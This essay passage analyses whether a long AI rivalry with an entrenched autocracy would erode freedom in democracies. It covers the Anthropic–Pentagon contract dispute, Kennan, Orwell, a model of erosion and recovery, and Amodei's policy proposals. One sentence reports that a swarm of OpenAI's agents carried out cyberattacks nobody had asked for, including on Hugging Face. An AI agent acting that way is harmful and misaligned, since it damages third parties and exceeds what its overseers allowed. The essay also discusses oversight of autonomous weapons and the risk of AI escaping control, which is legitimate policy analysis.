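Congress let an important spying power expire during an AI race with China, partly because members of both parties distrusted the people who would use it. That is hard to explain if rivalry steadily overrides other concerns, and it resembles the anti-statism that Friedberg describes. But the expiry did little to restrain surveillance in practice, because the agencies could continue under the old rules for nine months.

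### Who could still refuse?

During South Korea's brief martial law in December 2024, many of the troops at the National Assembly moved slowly and avoided using force. The Constitutional Court later said that citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who acted passively, had helped the assembly meet and vote. Drones given the same orders would presumably have sealed the building.

Events in Iran suggest that AI has not yet replaced obedient gunmen. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women kept defying the code, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in every province. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Rulers have long brought in foreigners when their own soldiers might refuse to shoot their neighbours. A reliable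 force of autonomous weapons would serve the same purpose without the need for foreign recruits.

Refusal can also mean telling the public, as Christopher Pyle did in 1970 about the Army's domestic spying. A programme that needs ten employees instead of a thousand has far fewer people who might object. Surveillance could lose this check long before any drone army exists, because the work is mostly reading and sorting.

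Autonomous weapons still need people to build, repair and supply them, and those people could also refuse. A soldier facing a crowd knows what the order means, but a mechanic may not know what a drone will do next week. As governments automate the work closest to the victims, the people still able to refuse will know less about what they are helping to do.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

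The companies that supply AI can also refuse to allow some government uses of it. Anthropic's contracts for national security work banned the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

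On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government also told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations, and the results differed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, she found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and was not based on any credible threat. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic outside the contract, according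 to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that the ruling did not overturn the San Francisco one because it concerned a different legal basis. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the appeals court in October to reconsider, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

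The department has a reasonable point about democracy, because voters did not choose Anthropic, and a private company with a veto over lawful military decisions would have a great deal of unaccountable power. Nothing in the dispute shows that officials were planning mass surveillance or fully autonomous attacks. Officials wanted the government, rather than a supplier, to decide what to do within the law.

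But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. If agencies can legally buy location records without a warrant, using AI to analyse those records for the whole population may be legal too. Anthropic's terms would have prevented some uses that Congress had never debated.

Foreign rivalry seems to have been more the legal basis for the department's action than its cause. Congress passed the 2018 law amid worries about Russian and Chinese technology suppliers, and the department used it against an American company after a disagreement over contract terms. The appeals court accepted that the law covered this risk, so it would be wrong to call the stated reason a mere pretext. Still, the timing and Lin's findings suggest the main issue was control over how the department could use the model. The department wants advanced AI partly because of China, but that does not explain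 why it tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The case shows how a power that a government acquires against foreign rivals can later help it put pressure on people at home. It also shows that a supplier's refusal is a weak restraint. Like a soldier's refusal, it matters when others also refuse, but the Defense Department already had contracts with several of Anthropic's competitors. One company can keep its own model out of a surveillance programme, but it can't stop the programme if another company will supply one that is nearly as good.

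### Would governments still need their people?

Lasswell thought in 1941 that machines were already depriving unskilled workers of their leverage, and AI could do the same to almost everyone. Von Knebel compares the result to the Gulf monarchies, where oil revenue pays for public services and rulers do not depend on taxing their citizens' work. Such governments can be stable and even popular without being democratic.

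Oil also gives a reason for doubt. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one of the freest countries in the world. Losing leverage may keep an autocracy from becoming democratic without making a democracy autocratic. Pensioners have little leverage of this kind, since few of them fight or work, but democracies still spend enormous sums on them, largely because they vote.

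Neither example settles the matter, because most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. There has never been a free country where almost nobody's work was needed. In such a country, elections would presumably continue for some time, but a government that ignored the results would have less to fear from a general strike.

Von Knebel sees some remaining sources of leverage over governments. Citizens may still pay for wars through taxes, and AI development still depends on skilled researchers and engineers, whom countries compete to attract. These workers could bargain with a government, but they are a tiny group and may not use their influence for anyone else. Cheap autonomous weapons might also spread to private groups, which would give rulers a reason to fear the public. That would be a dangerous way to protect freedom, and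 governments would probably respond with more surveillance.

Rivalry used to increase citizens' leverage over their rulers, which helps explain why rulers extended the vote around major wars. A rivalry fought mostly with AI would still give governments reasons to spy and keep secrets, but less reason to bargain with their citizens. This leverage will probably disappear more slowly than the other restraints, because armies can automate their patrols and spy agencies can automate their reading long before an economy can automate most of its work. In the meantime, voters and workers could still force a government to limit its surveillance and weapons, if they know enough about both to object.

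## How much value would be lost if the rivalry never ended?

American leaders had reason to expect the Cold War to end, because their strategy depended on the Soviet Union changing. Diplomat George Kennan argued in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947) that the United States should patiently contain Soviet expansion until the strain led to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". An entrenched AI autocracy is by definition practically impossible to overthrow or reform, so free countries could not plan on either outcome.

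### The weaknesses Kennan was counting on

Kennan asked what ten or fifteen years of containment would do to Russia. War and forced labour had exhausted the population, and he thought even the cruellest dictatorship could drive people only so hard. The economy was lopsided, with plenty of heavy industry but hardly any highway network. Stalin had taken twelve years to secure his position after Lenin's death, millions of people had died in the process, and nobody knew what would happen when Stalin himself died. The Communist Party had also destroyed every independent organisation, so if the party ever split, nothing else could hold the country together.

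He predicted the outcome correctly, but even an autocracy with all these weaknesses lasted decades longer than he expected. The Soviet regime survived Stalin's death in 1953 and did not collapse until 1991.

AI could remove most of these weaknesses. Machines do not become exhausted, surveillance could reveal a split in the party before it spread, and an AI system might keep following a dead ruler's instructions. The economic weakness is harder to remove. A regime could be secure at home and still fall so far behind economically that it stopped being dangerous, which would end the rivalry even if the regime survived.

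The regime might also become less hostile, so even a permanent regime would not guarantee a permanent rivalry, though it would make one more likely. Kennan thought Soviet leaders exaggerated foreign threats to justify their dictatorship. Once they claimed to have eliminated capitalism in Russia, they could no longer blame it for opposition at home, so they blamed capitalists abroad. Millions of officials owed their jobs to this supposed threat. A ruler whom nobody can remove has less need of an excuse, and if policing is automated, fewer officials depend on a foreign threat for their jobs. But free countries would still shelter the autocracy's dissidents, and each side would still fear a sudden advance in the other's AI.

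In a telegram from Moscow in February 1946, Kennan warned that the greatest danger for Americans was becoming like the communists they were dealing with. He also thought staying free was good strategy. If the United States visibly coped with its own problems, communism would look less attractive and Moscow would be under more strain. Free countries would lose part of this reason to stay free if no amount of strain could change their rival, though they might still want to impress possible allies.

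### Orwell's stable world

George Orwell's October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb* describes a rivalry that nobody wins. Orwell thought that cheap, simple weapons such as muskets and rifles gave ordinary people a chance against their rulers, while expensive ones such as tanks and battleships favoured despotism. Only three or four countries seemed able to make an atomic bomb, so he expected two or three enormous states to divide the world between them, each ruled by an oligarchy that chose its own members. These states would tacitly agree not to use the bomb on one another, and their subjects would lose any power to revolt. The result might be as "horribly stable" as the slave empires of antiquity. Orwell put three such states into *Nineteen Eighty-Four* a few years later.

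As Orwell predicted, the nuclear powers avoided using the bomb on one another, but he was wrong that it would make revolt impossible. In 1989 crowds helped bring down communist governments across Eastern Europe, although the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. A bomb that destroys a whole city is little use against a crowd in one of its squares, but surveillance and armed drones would be very useful. Orwell's prediction about revolt therefore fits AI better than it fitted the bomb.

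His rule about cost is harder to apply. Training a leading AI model and running millions of copies takes huge data centres, so AI resembles the battleship. But small drones are cheap, and so is copying a trained model. Amodei expects the expense of training and running models to matter more. He fears a world of autocratic spheres, where ordinary people would have no powerful AI of their own with which to resist. A balance of power would protect governments from each other, but it would not protect people from their own government.

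Orwell thought that oligarchies, under "one disguise or another", already ruled all three of his empires, so he did not need to explain how a democracy would turn into one of these states. Amodei, by contrast, argues that a democratic government could use AI tools to seize power at home because they need so few people to operate them. He adds that some of the safeguards against this are already gradually eroding in some democracies. The erosion that the garrison-state argument describes could end in a world of autocratic blocs, but how likely that is depends on how often free countries erode and whether they recover.

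### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

The best-known reason to expect poor recovery is the *ratchet effect*, which the economist Robert Higgs described in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. As Coyne explains in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, Higgs divided each crisis into five stages. Government grows at its normal rate until the crisis arrives, expands quickly because the public demands action, and reaches a peak. It shrinks when the danger passes, but not all the way, and then grows from a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis.

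Higgs thought the main cause was a change in what people believe government should do. When officials drop some emergency measures, people worry less about those that remain. Groups that benefit from the new arrangements defend them. Officials also learn to run the controls more smoothly, which makes them less irritating. Eventually many citizens are too young to remember anything else. In a rivalry that lasted for centuries, nobody alive would remember the country as it was before.

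The statistical evidence for a general ratchet is weaker. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined American federal spending since 1800, which seemed to ratchet upwards after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After adjusting for war-related spending and for the way each year's figure depends on the last, Holcombe could clearly identify only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression. Both coincided with a broader change in how fast government was growing, which may have had other causes.

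This result counts against the idea that every crisis permanently enlarges government, but it is weaker evidence about freedom. Higgs himself argued that spending is a poor measure of power, because an agency with a small budget can have wide authority over citizens. A secret surveillance programme run mostly by AI could have enormous reach and barely show up in the budget.

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003) object to the ratchet theory on other grounds. They ask what mechanism would keep emergency powers in place, and whether a ratchet would necessarily be bad. They also criticise the view that courts should enforce constitutional rules as strictly in an emergency as at other times. In a later reply to a critic, they suggest that Americans may have kept supporting security measures after the September 2001 attacks because they had learned that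 an attack could kill thousands of people instead of hundreds. That would make preventing attacks more valuable, and people might reasonably accept a moderate loss of liberty in return.

A lasting restriction on freedom is not always a mistake, but a country that accepts one for a good reason has still lost some freedom. Citizens also need accurate information to learn from events. They can change their minds when a danger turns out to be smaller than officials claimed, as Americans could after the supposed Soviet lead in missiles proved false, but not if the relevant facts stay secret.

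A long rivalry may also become routine. The political scientist Samuel Huntington observed that the longer a given military force seems to deter an enemy, the more tempting it is to think that a slightly smaller one would do. American opinion did not grow steadily more militaristic during the Cold War. From about 1968 until the late 1970s, more Americans wanted to cut military spending than to raise it. The balance reversed around 1980, just after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and reversed again within a few years.

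A routine rivalry could help freedom if people got used to the danger and stopped supporting the measures against it, or harm freedom if they got used to the measures. Secret surveillance is easier to get used to than high taxes or a draft, so a ratchet, in which governments gain powers and don't give them back, is plausible for the least visible powers but doubtful for government in general.

### Erosion and recovery

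A simple model shows what permanence does. Suppose a country is always either free or eroded. Each year a free country has a chance *e* of eroding, and an eroded country has a chance *r* of becoming free again, which is the recovery rate. If *p* is the probability that the country is eroded in year *t*, then the next year it is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t(1-r) + (1-p_t)\,e$$

The first part covers countries that had already eroded and did not recover, and the second covers countries that have just eroded. Over a long enough period, erosions and recoveries balance, so that *pr* equals (1 − *p*)*e*. The long-run share of time that a country spends eroded is therefore

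$$p = \frac{e}{e+r}$$

The table assumes that a country starts free and that its freedom has a 1% chance of eroding each year. The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this kind of rivalry.

| Yearly recovery rate | Average length of an erosion | Chance of being eroded after 45 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | Long-run share of time eroded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
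| 4% | 25 years | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 36% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| 0 | Permanent | 36% | 63% | 99% | 100% |

The Cold War lasted about 45 years, which is too short to distinguish a country that recovers once in a thousand years from one that never recovers. It does help rule out such slow recovery for the United States of that time, because the government ended its main secret domestic programmes after about six to thirty years.

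Recovery matters as much as erosion because the long-run share of time spent eroded depends only on the ratio between the two rates. If the erosion rate *e* is 1% and the recovery rate *r* is 0.1%, either doubling *r* or halving *e* reduces that share from 91% to 83%. To reduce it to 50%, a country would have to limit erosion to once in a thousand years of freedom, or recover after a century on average. Recovering within a century looks easier, so a country that worries only about preventing the first loss of freedom may neglect the better opportunity to preserve the means of reversing it.

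Taiwan took roughly forty years to end its dictatorship and South Korea took roughly twenty-five, which would fit a recovery rate of about 3% a year. That rate is probably too high, because it comes only from two countries that did recover. Both governments also depended on soldiers and workers who could refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced those people, recovery could become much slower.

The model also treats every erosion alike, which makes its results too optimistic. Suppose that nine erosions in ten last 25 years on average, but the tenth is permanent. A country would look healthy for centuries, regaining its freedom each time it lost it. Yet after about 850 years it would have an even chance of having lost its freedom permanently, and in the long run that loss would be certain. Over such periods, the average recovery time matters less than whether some kinds of erosion are permanent.

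### Adding up the value

The share of time eroded becomes a loss of value once we know how much of the future is at stake and how bad erosion is. Let *s* be the autocracy's share of the future, which the calculation takes as given, and let *a* be the value of each unit of that share compared with a unit in a free country. Let *d* be the fraction of its value that a country loses while it is eroded. The total is

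$$V = s\,a + (1-s)(1-p\,d)$$

If every country were free forever, V would be 1. The first term is the value that remains under the autocracy, and the second is the value of the free remainder minus the loss from erosion.

Suppose the autocracy controls 30% of the future, each unit of its share is worth a tenth as much as a unit in a free country, and an eroded country loses half its value. Without any erosion, V is 0.73. The missing 0.27 is the loss from the autocracy's own share, and an estimate that considered only that share would leave out any loss from erosion. If free countries are eroded 20% of the time, V falls to 0.66. If they are eroded 91% of the time, it falls to 0.41.

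In the last case, erosion accounts for a loss of 0.32, which is more than the autocracy destroys within its own borders. The total loss of 59% would pass the lower threshold for an existential catastrophe (50%) but not the higher one (90%). With fast recovery, erosion adds only about a quarter to the loss. For the same yearly chance of erosion, the speed of recovery therefore determines whether erosion is a modest addition to the harm or the larger part of it.

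All these numbers are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to *d*.

| Value an eroded country loses (*d*) | V if eroded 20% of the time | V if eroded 91% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.22 |

At 10%, even near-permanent erosion costs only 0.06. The garrison-state argument needs both slow recovery and deep damage to reach its more alarming conclusions.

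The loss also depends on *a*, the value of life under the autocracy. Someone who thinks people there could live fairly well might set *a* at 0.5 instead of 0.1. That reduces the loss inside the autocracy and also limits the loss outside, because a free country that became exactly like its rival would then lose only half its value.

### What does an eroded country lose?

The most obvious loss is liberty. People in a country whose freedoms have eroded might not be able to criticise the government, organise against it or keep their messages private. These losses are usually unequal. Most citizens may live much as before while the government watches and punishes dissidents, immigrants or members of a minority, so the average loss can look small even when a few people are severely harmed.

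Losing open inquiry could do more damage over a long period, because it makes other mistakes harder to correct. In the 1950s the American government dismissed employees for being gay, and few people objected. That changed largely because gay people and their allies could organise, publish and argue in public. Any society today probably has moral errors that most of its members do not notice. A country that suppressed the people who would point them out could keep those errors for centuries, even if it treated everyone else kindly.

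Moral and political variety has a similar value, because countries that try different laws and ways of living can learn from each other's successes and failures. The autocracy has already taken its share of the future out of this process. If competition then pushed the remaining countries towards the same secretive institutions, they could all make the same mistake, with no country left to show them an alternative.

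Military spending also uses resources that people could otherwise enjoy. In the United States it averaged about 7.5% of national output during the Cold War. A country can spend heavily on weapons and stay free, so most of this loss does not belong in *d*. It would reduce the value of the whole free remainder, whether or not a country eroded. If value were proportional to resources, spending 7.5% of them on weapons would reduce V from 0.73 to about 0.68 before any erosion. The true loss might be smaller, since people in a very rich society would miss the last few per cent of their wealth less than people in a poor one would.

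Whether a damaged democracy is nearer to freedom or to autocracy depends mainly on whether its people can still remove the government. When *a* is 0.1, the halfway point between a free country and the autocracy is a loss of 45%, so the 50% loss in the main example describes a country slightly closer to its rival than to freedom. Most Americans lost far less than that during the Cold War, since voters could replace their leaders and newspapers could expose them. A loss of 5% or 10% might be a fairer guess for the rivalry's effects there, although the loss was much larger for people the FBI tried to ruin.

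Deeper erosion probably also lasts longer, because it destroys the elections, courts and reporting that help a mildly eroded country recover. If a mild erosion removed 5% of a country's value, happened once in every fifty years of freedom and lasted twenty years, it would reduce the country's long-run value by about 1.4%. A severe erosion that removed 70%, happened once in every thousand years of freedom and lasted a thousand years would reduce it by 35%, about twenty-five times as much, despite being twenty times rarer. How often democracies suffer minor losses of freedom could therefore be a very misleading guide to the risk.

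### How different ethical views count the loss

Someone who cares only about people's happiness could think *d* is small. A government might read everyone's messages and keep its AI programme secret while most people stayed healthy, rich and content. On this view, liberty matters mainly because unaccountable governments tend to treat people badly eventually.

Other views put more weight on power itself. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. On this account, a contented population that could not remove its rulers would have lost a great deal. People who give priority to the worst off would also see a large loss, because they do not think the majority's comfort makes up for how suspected enemies are treated.

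The largest estimates of the loss come from people who think the future could be far better than the present but that humanity does not yet know how to make it so. They would care most about open inquiry and variety, because even a pleasant society might miss nearly all the value it could have had if it stopped looking for something better. This worry is reasonable, but it assumes that free societies would find and choose the better future, which is far from certain. If they would miss most of that value anyway, less would be lost if their freedom eroded.

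Views also differ on how much the distant future matters. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, the weighted share of time eroded is approximately *e* divided by the sum of *e*, *r* and the discount rate. For a country that starts free, that share is about 17% if recovery is fast, 48% if it takes a thousand years and 50% if it never happens. Slow recovery is still much worse than fast recovery, but permanent erosion is hardly worse than erosion that lasts a thousand years. Anyone who discounts the future this way should therefore worry less about permanence and more about the next few generations, though many philosophers reject discounting people's welfare merely because they live later.

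### Temporary erosion

A single temporary erosion causes little loss over the long run. If a country loses half its value for 45 years and then recovers completely, it loses about 2% of its value over a thousand years and about 0.2% over ten thousand. But those 45 years may be most of a person's life, so the long-run calculation is a poor guide to what the people living through them should tolerate.

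Temporary erosion matters more if it keeps happening, since a country that recovers every time may still be less free for a fifth of its history. It also matters more if the government does something irreversible in the meantime. Forty-five years would be plenty of time to build automated police and weapons that made the government impossible to remove.

### Do countries erode together?

Whether countries erode at the same time affects the chance of having no free country left, but not V, which is an average. Suppose the free remainder consists of ten countries, each eroded 20% of the time. All ten will be eroded at once only about one year in ten million if they erode independently, but one year in five if they always erode together.

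Free societies would probably erode together to some extent, because they would face the same rival, react to the same crises and share intelligence. Many might also buy their AI from the same few companies. But a country next to the autocracy would face different dangers than one across an ocean, and countries would start with different courts, parties and traditions.

If free countries eroded together, they could also recover more slowly, which would lower the average as well. Free countries can shelter exiles, publish what another government hides and put pressure on their allies. If every country had eroded, nobody outside could do these things, and citizens might have no free society to compare with their own. A few countries that stayed free could therefore be worth more than their size suggests. The leading democracy would matter most because of its share of the value. If it accounts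 for half the value of the free remainder, its erosion counts as much as that of all the others combined.

### Erosion that would have happened anyway

The garrison-state argument should count only the erosion that the rivalry causes, so the right comparison is with a world where the autocracy exists but is not a permanent rival. If *p*₀ is the share of time that free countries would be eroded in that world, the loss caused by the rivalry is

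$$(1-s)(p-p_0)\,d$$

This can be negative, because rivalry sometimes makes countries freer, as it did when the Cold War gave Washington a reason to oppose segregation.

Suppose that without the rivalry, a free country would have a 0.5% chance of eroding each year and, once eroded, a 4% chance of recovering each year. Free countries would then be eroded 11% of the time. If the rivalry doubled the chance of erosion to 1% and cut the chance of recovery to 0.1%, it would be responsible for 0.28 of the 0.32 lost to erosion in the worst case above.

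But AI could make recovery slow even without a foreign rival. Cheap surveillance and obedient weapons would help any government that wanted to stay in power. If the recovery rate were 0.1% in both cases, free countries would be eroded 83% of the time without the rivalry and 91% with it. The total loss to erosion would still be 0.32, but only about 0.03 of it would come from the rivalry. Ending the rivalry would then save very little, and free countries would have to protect their ability to recover with or without a dangerous enemy.

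## Can democracies compete without copying their rival?

Free countries could compete with an entrenched AI autocracy and stay free if the tools they need for defence are mostly different from the ones that would destroy their freedom. Amodei relies on this hope in his main rule, that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He accepts premise 1 of the garrison-state argument, that free countries must compete, but not that they must use every tool their rival uses.

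### Testing the rule

Domestic mass surveillance is the easy case because a country that gave it up would lose little in a contest with a foreign power. The Church Committee found that decades of spying on American dissenters had done little for security. AI companies do need to look for spies among their employees, but that doesn't require anyone to read the rest of the country's messages.

Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because a drone that could defend Taiwan could also patrol an American city. A rule against whatever makes a government harder to remove would be clearer than a rule against becoming "more like" the adversary. The United States and the Soviet Union both had conscripts and nuclear missiles, and the important difference was that Americans could vote their leaders out. Under the clearer rule, a democracy could build as many drones as its rival, as long as no small group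 of officials could turn them on the public.

The hardest case is a forbidden tool that would decide the contest. Suppose a country could stop its rival from stealing every new model only by monitoring everyone's communications, and that falling behind would probably mean defeat. Let *q* be how much giving up the tool adds to the chance of defeat, and *x* the chance that using it permanently erodes the country's freedom. If *a* is again the value of life under the autocracy and *d* the value that erosion destroys, giving up the tool is better when

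$$q(1-a) < x\,d$$

With *a* at 0.1, *d* at 0.5 and a 20% chance of permanent erosion, the country should give up the tool only if doing so raises the chance of defeat by less than about 11 percentage points. Amodei's rule would ban the tool even above that threshold, and an absolute ban is hard to defend if defeat would end freedom anyway.

These cases should be rare in the garrison-state scenario, though, because neither side can gain a decisive military advantage. Officials will probably call many tools decisive that are not, and secrecy makes such claims hard to check. A sensible compromise would keep the ban as the default and allow an exception only if the legislature approved it for a fixed period.

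### Amodei's proposals for putting the rule into law

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed several laws to protect civil liberties. He wants courts, legislatures and senior officers to oversee fully autonomous weapons, so that the weapons do not simply carry out any order. A judge or legal review panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. Such oversight mainly addresses premise 3, that emergency practices become permanent, because leaders who lost an election could not use the weapons to stay in office.

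An off switch suits war better than a rule requiring a judge's permission because it causes no delay until somebody objects. But an enemy who learned to trigger it could disarm the country, so the armed forces would want few people to control it and even fewer to know how it worked. The judges would also need to know what the weapons were doing.

Amodei would ban any use of fully autonomous weapons at home, including by the police. This answers premise 4, because with the ban in place a country could own the weapons and still lose little of what makes it valuable. The ban would need an exception for shooting down enemy drones over American cities, and a government that wanted to misuse the weapons would probably start by abusing that exception.

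A democracy can respond to premise 2, that competition rewards surveillance, by closing the legal gap that lets its agencies buy personal data without a warrant. Foreign rivalry explains little of the trade in this data, so a free country could give up most of these purchases without falling behind.

He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have a right to use AI at least as capable as any the government may use against them. This answers premise 4 by protecting people's ability to challenge officials. Agencies would also gain less from keeping models secret, since an agency that used a classified model against someone would have to offer that person an equally good one. But people who never learn that the government is watching them could not use this right.

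The most ambitious proposal is a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips, defend one another and deny advanced chips to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt similar safeguards at home, and other countries could join once they met the standards. The coalition answers premise 2 by changing what competition rewards, because a government that began repressing its people would risk losing its chips and its allies. It also weakens premise 1, since no member would have to match the autocracy alone.

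Such a coalition would probably make exceptions, as NATO did. The treaty that created NATO in 1949 refers to democracy and individual liberty, but Portugal was a founding member while it was a dictatorship, largely because the alliance wanted air bases in the Azores. Greece stayed in NATO under military rule from 1967 to 1974. An AI coalition might similarly overlook repression in a country whose factories it needed, and it could hardly expel the United States, which would supply much of the technology.

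Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed group cannot inspect dangerous AI projects outside its borders, and that countries will resist rules they did not help write. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectors covered rivals as well as friends. This is a good reason not to rely on the coalition alone, but members of a coalition can also negotiate with rivals, as the United States did when it belonged to NATO and negotiated arms control with Moscow.

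### Spending a lead on caution

By September, Amodei had decided that AI was advancing too fast even for the leading companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the improvement of AI models without halting it. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

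His plan begins with independent evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators answer premise 2 more directly than the rest of the plan does, because a company could let outsiders see and report what it was doing while keeping its model weights from foreign spies.

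Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that under Amodei's plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A country with a six-month lead could therefore delay six months for caution, but only once. In a rivalry that lasted for generations, the delay would soon stop helping unless the other side slowed down too.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. One country might have the best model while the other had more robots in its factories, and a small lead might disappear with the next release. Military strength also depends on energy, manufacturing and allies. If Bauschard is right, a democracy could give up some dangerous tools and remain safe, which weakens premise 1. He adds that a very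 large American lead could tempt Beijing to attack Taiwan or sabotage American projects before it was too late.

Bauschard is less convincing when he argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they didn't, they could use it to dominate democracies.

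Other critics disagree about who would benefit. Leavy (2026) states the hawkish objection in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger.

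Karpf's objection is the most relevant to free institutions, since voters did not choose the people running AI companies. Amodei (2026) partly answers it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. That would make the limits more accountable but also give the government more control over AI.

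### The trust dilemma

If both sides slowed down, a democracy would not have to choose between being cautious and keeping its lead. Supporters of racing usually think a mutual slowdown is impossible because the contest is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which racing is better for each state whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a *trust dilemma*, in which a state should race only if it expects its rival to race.

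Katzke and Futerman's payoff table fits their description only if the first number in each pair is the column state's payoff. The table gives (2, 0) when only the column state races and (0, 2) when only the row state does. By the usual convention, the first number is the row state's payoff. A state would then get 2 for holding back while its rival races and only 1 for racing too, so it should always hold back and there would be no dilemma.

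The table below uses that corrected reading. It also includes two sets of payoffs from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which first sets out the case for racing and then revises it.

| Outcome for one state | Katzke and Futerman | The case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
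| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How likely the rival's restraint must be before holding back is better | More than 11% | Never better | Never better |

The last row comes from comparing expected payoffs. If *c* is the chance that the rival holds back, then with Katzke and Futerman's numbers holding back is better when

$$10c > 2c + (1-c)$$

which is true when *c* is above one in nine. This supports their claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But the threshold is so low partly because, in their table, being the only one to hold back is just slightly worse than a race. If it meant conquest, and its payoff were −20 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 72% sure of its rival.

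Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But it is still weakly dominant, since with these payoffs racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on their other claims that cooperation has further benefits and that one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

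That last claim is plausible. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu writes that he has no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same models without him. He also doesn't trust Anthropic with the most advanced AI, much as Amodei doesn't trust the Chinese Communist Party with it.

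A long stalemate should make cooperation easier in one respect, because misplaced trust is less likely to be fatal. If neither side can gain a decisive military advantage, a state that discovers cheating has time to respond. But the treaty that Katzke and Futerman propose would cover only superintelligence, whose development needs enormous data centres that satellites can see. They think a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The agreement could therefore end the most dangerous race but leave much of the pressure from drones, hacking and espionage.

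### Would an entrenched autocracy keep its word?

A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades has some reason to keep agreements, since he will have to deal with the same countries again. Democracies can be unreliable too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, both times under a new president.

The Soviet record suggests that inspection matters more than the type of government in whether a country keeps an arms treaty. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched. But it secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme while belonging to the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections. Western governments learned much of what they knew about that programme from a scientist who defected in 1989. An autocracy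 with AI surveillance might catch such people before they left, so free countries would have to rely more on other evidence.

The autocracy might also want a treaty less than the democracies would. Katzke and Futerman think states should avoid racing partly because superintelligence would concentrate power at home, but a dictator might welcome that. He would still fear losing control of the AI that kept him in office. Gardels, in *Why China Will Rule AI* (2026), describes the Chinese Communist Party as determined to stop any AI that threatens its rule, so there is at least one danger both sides would want to avoid.

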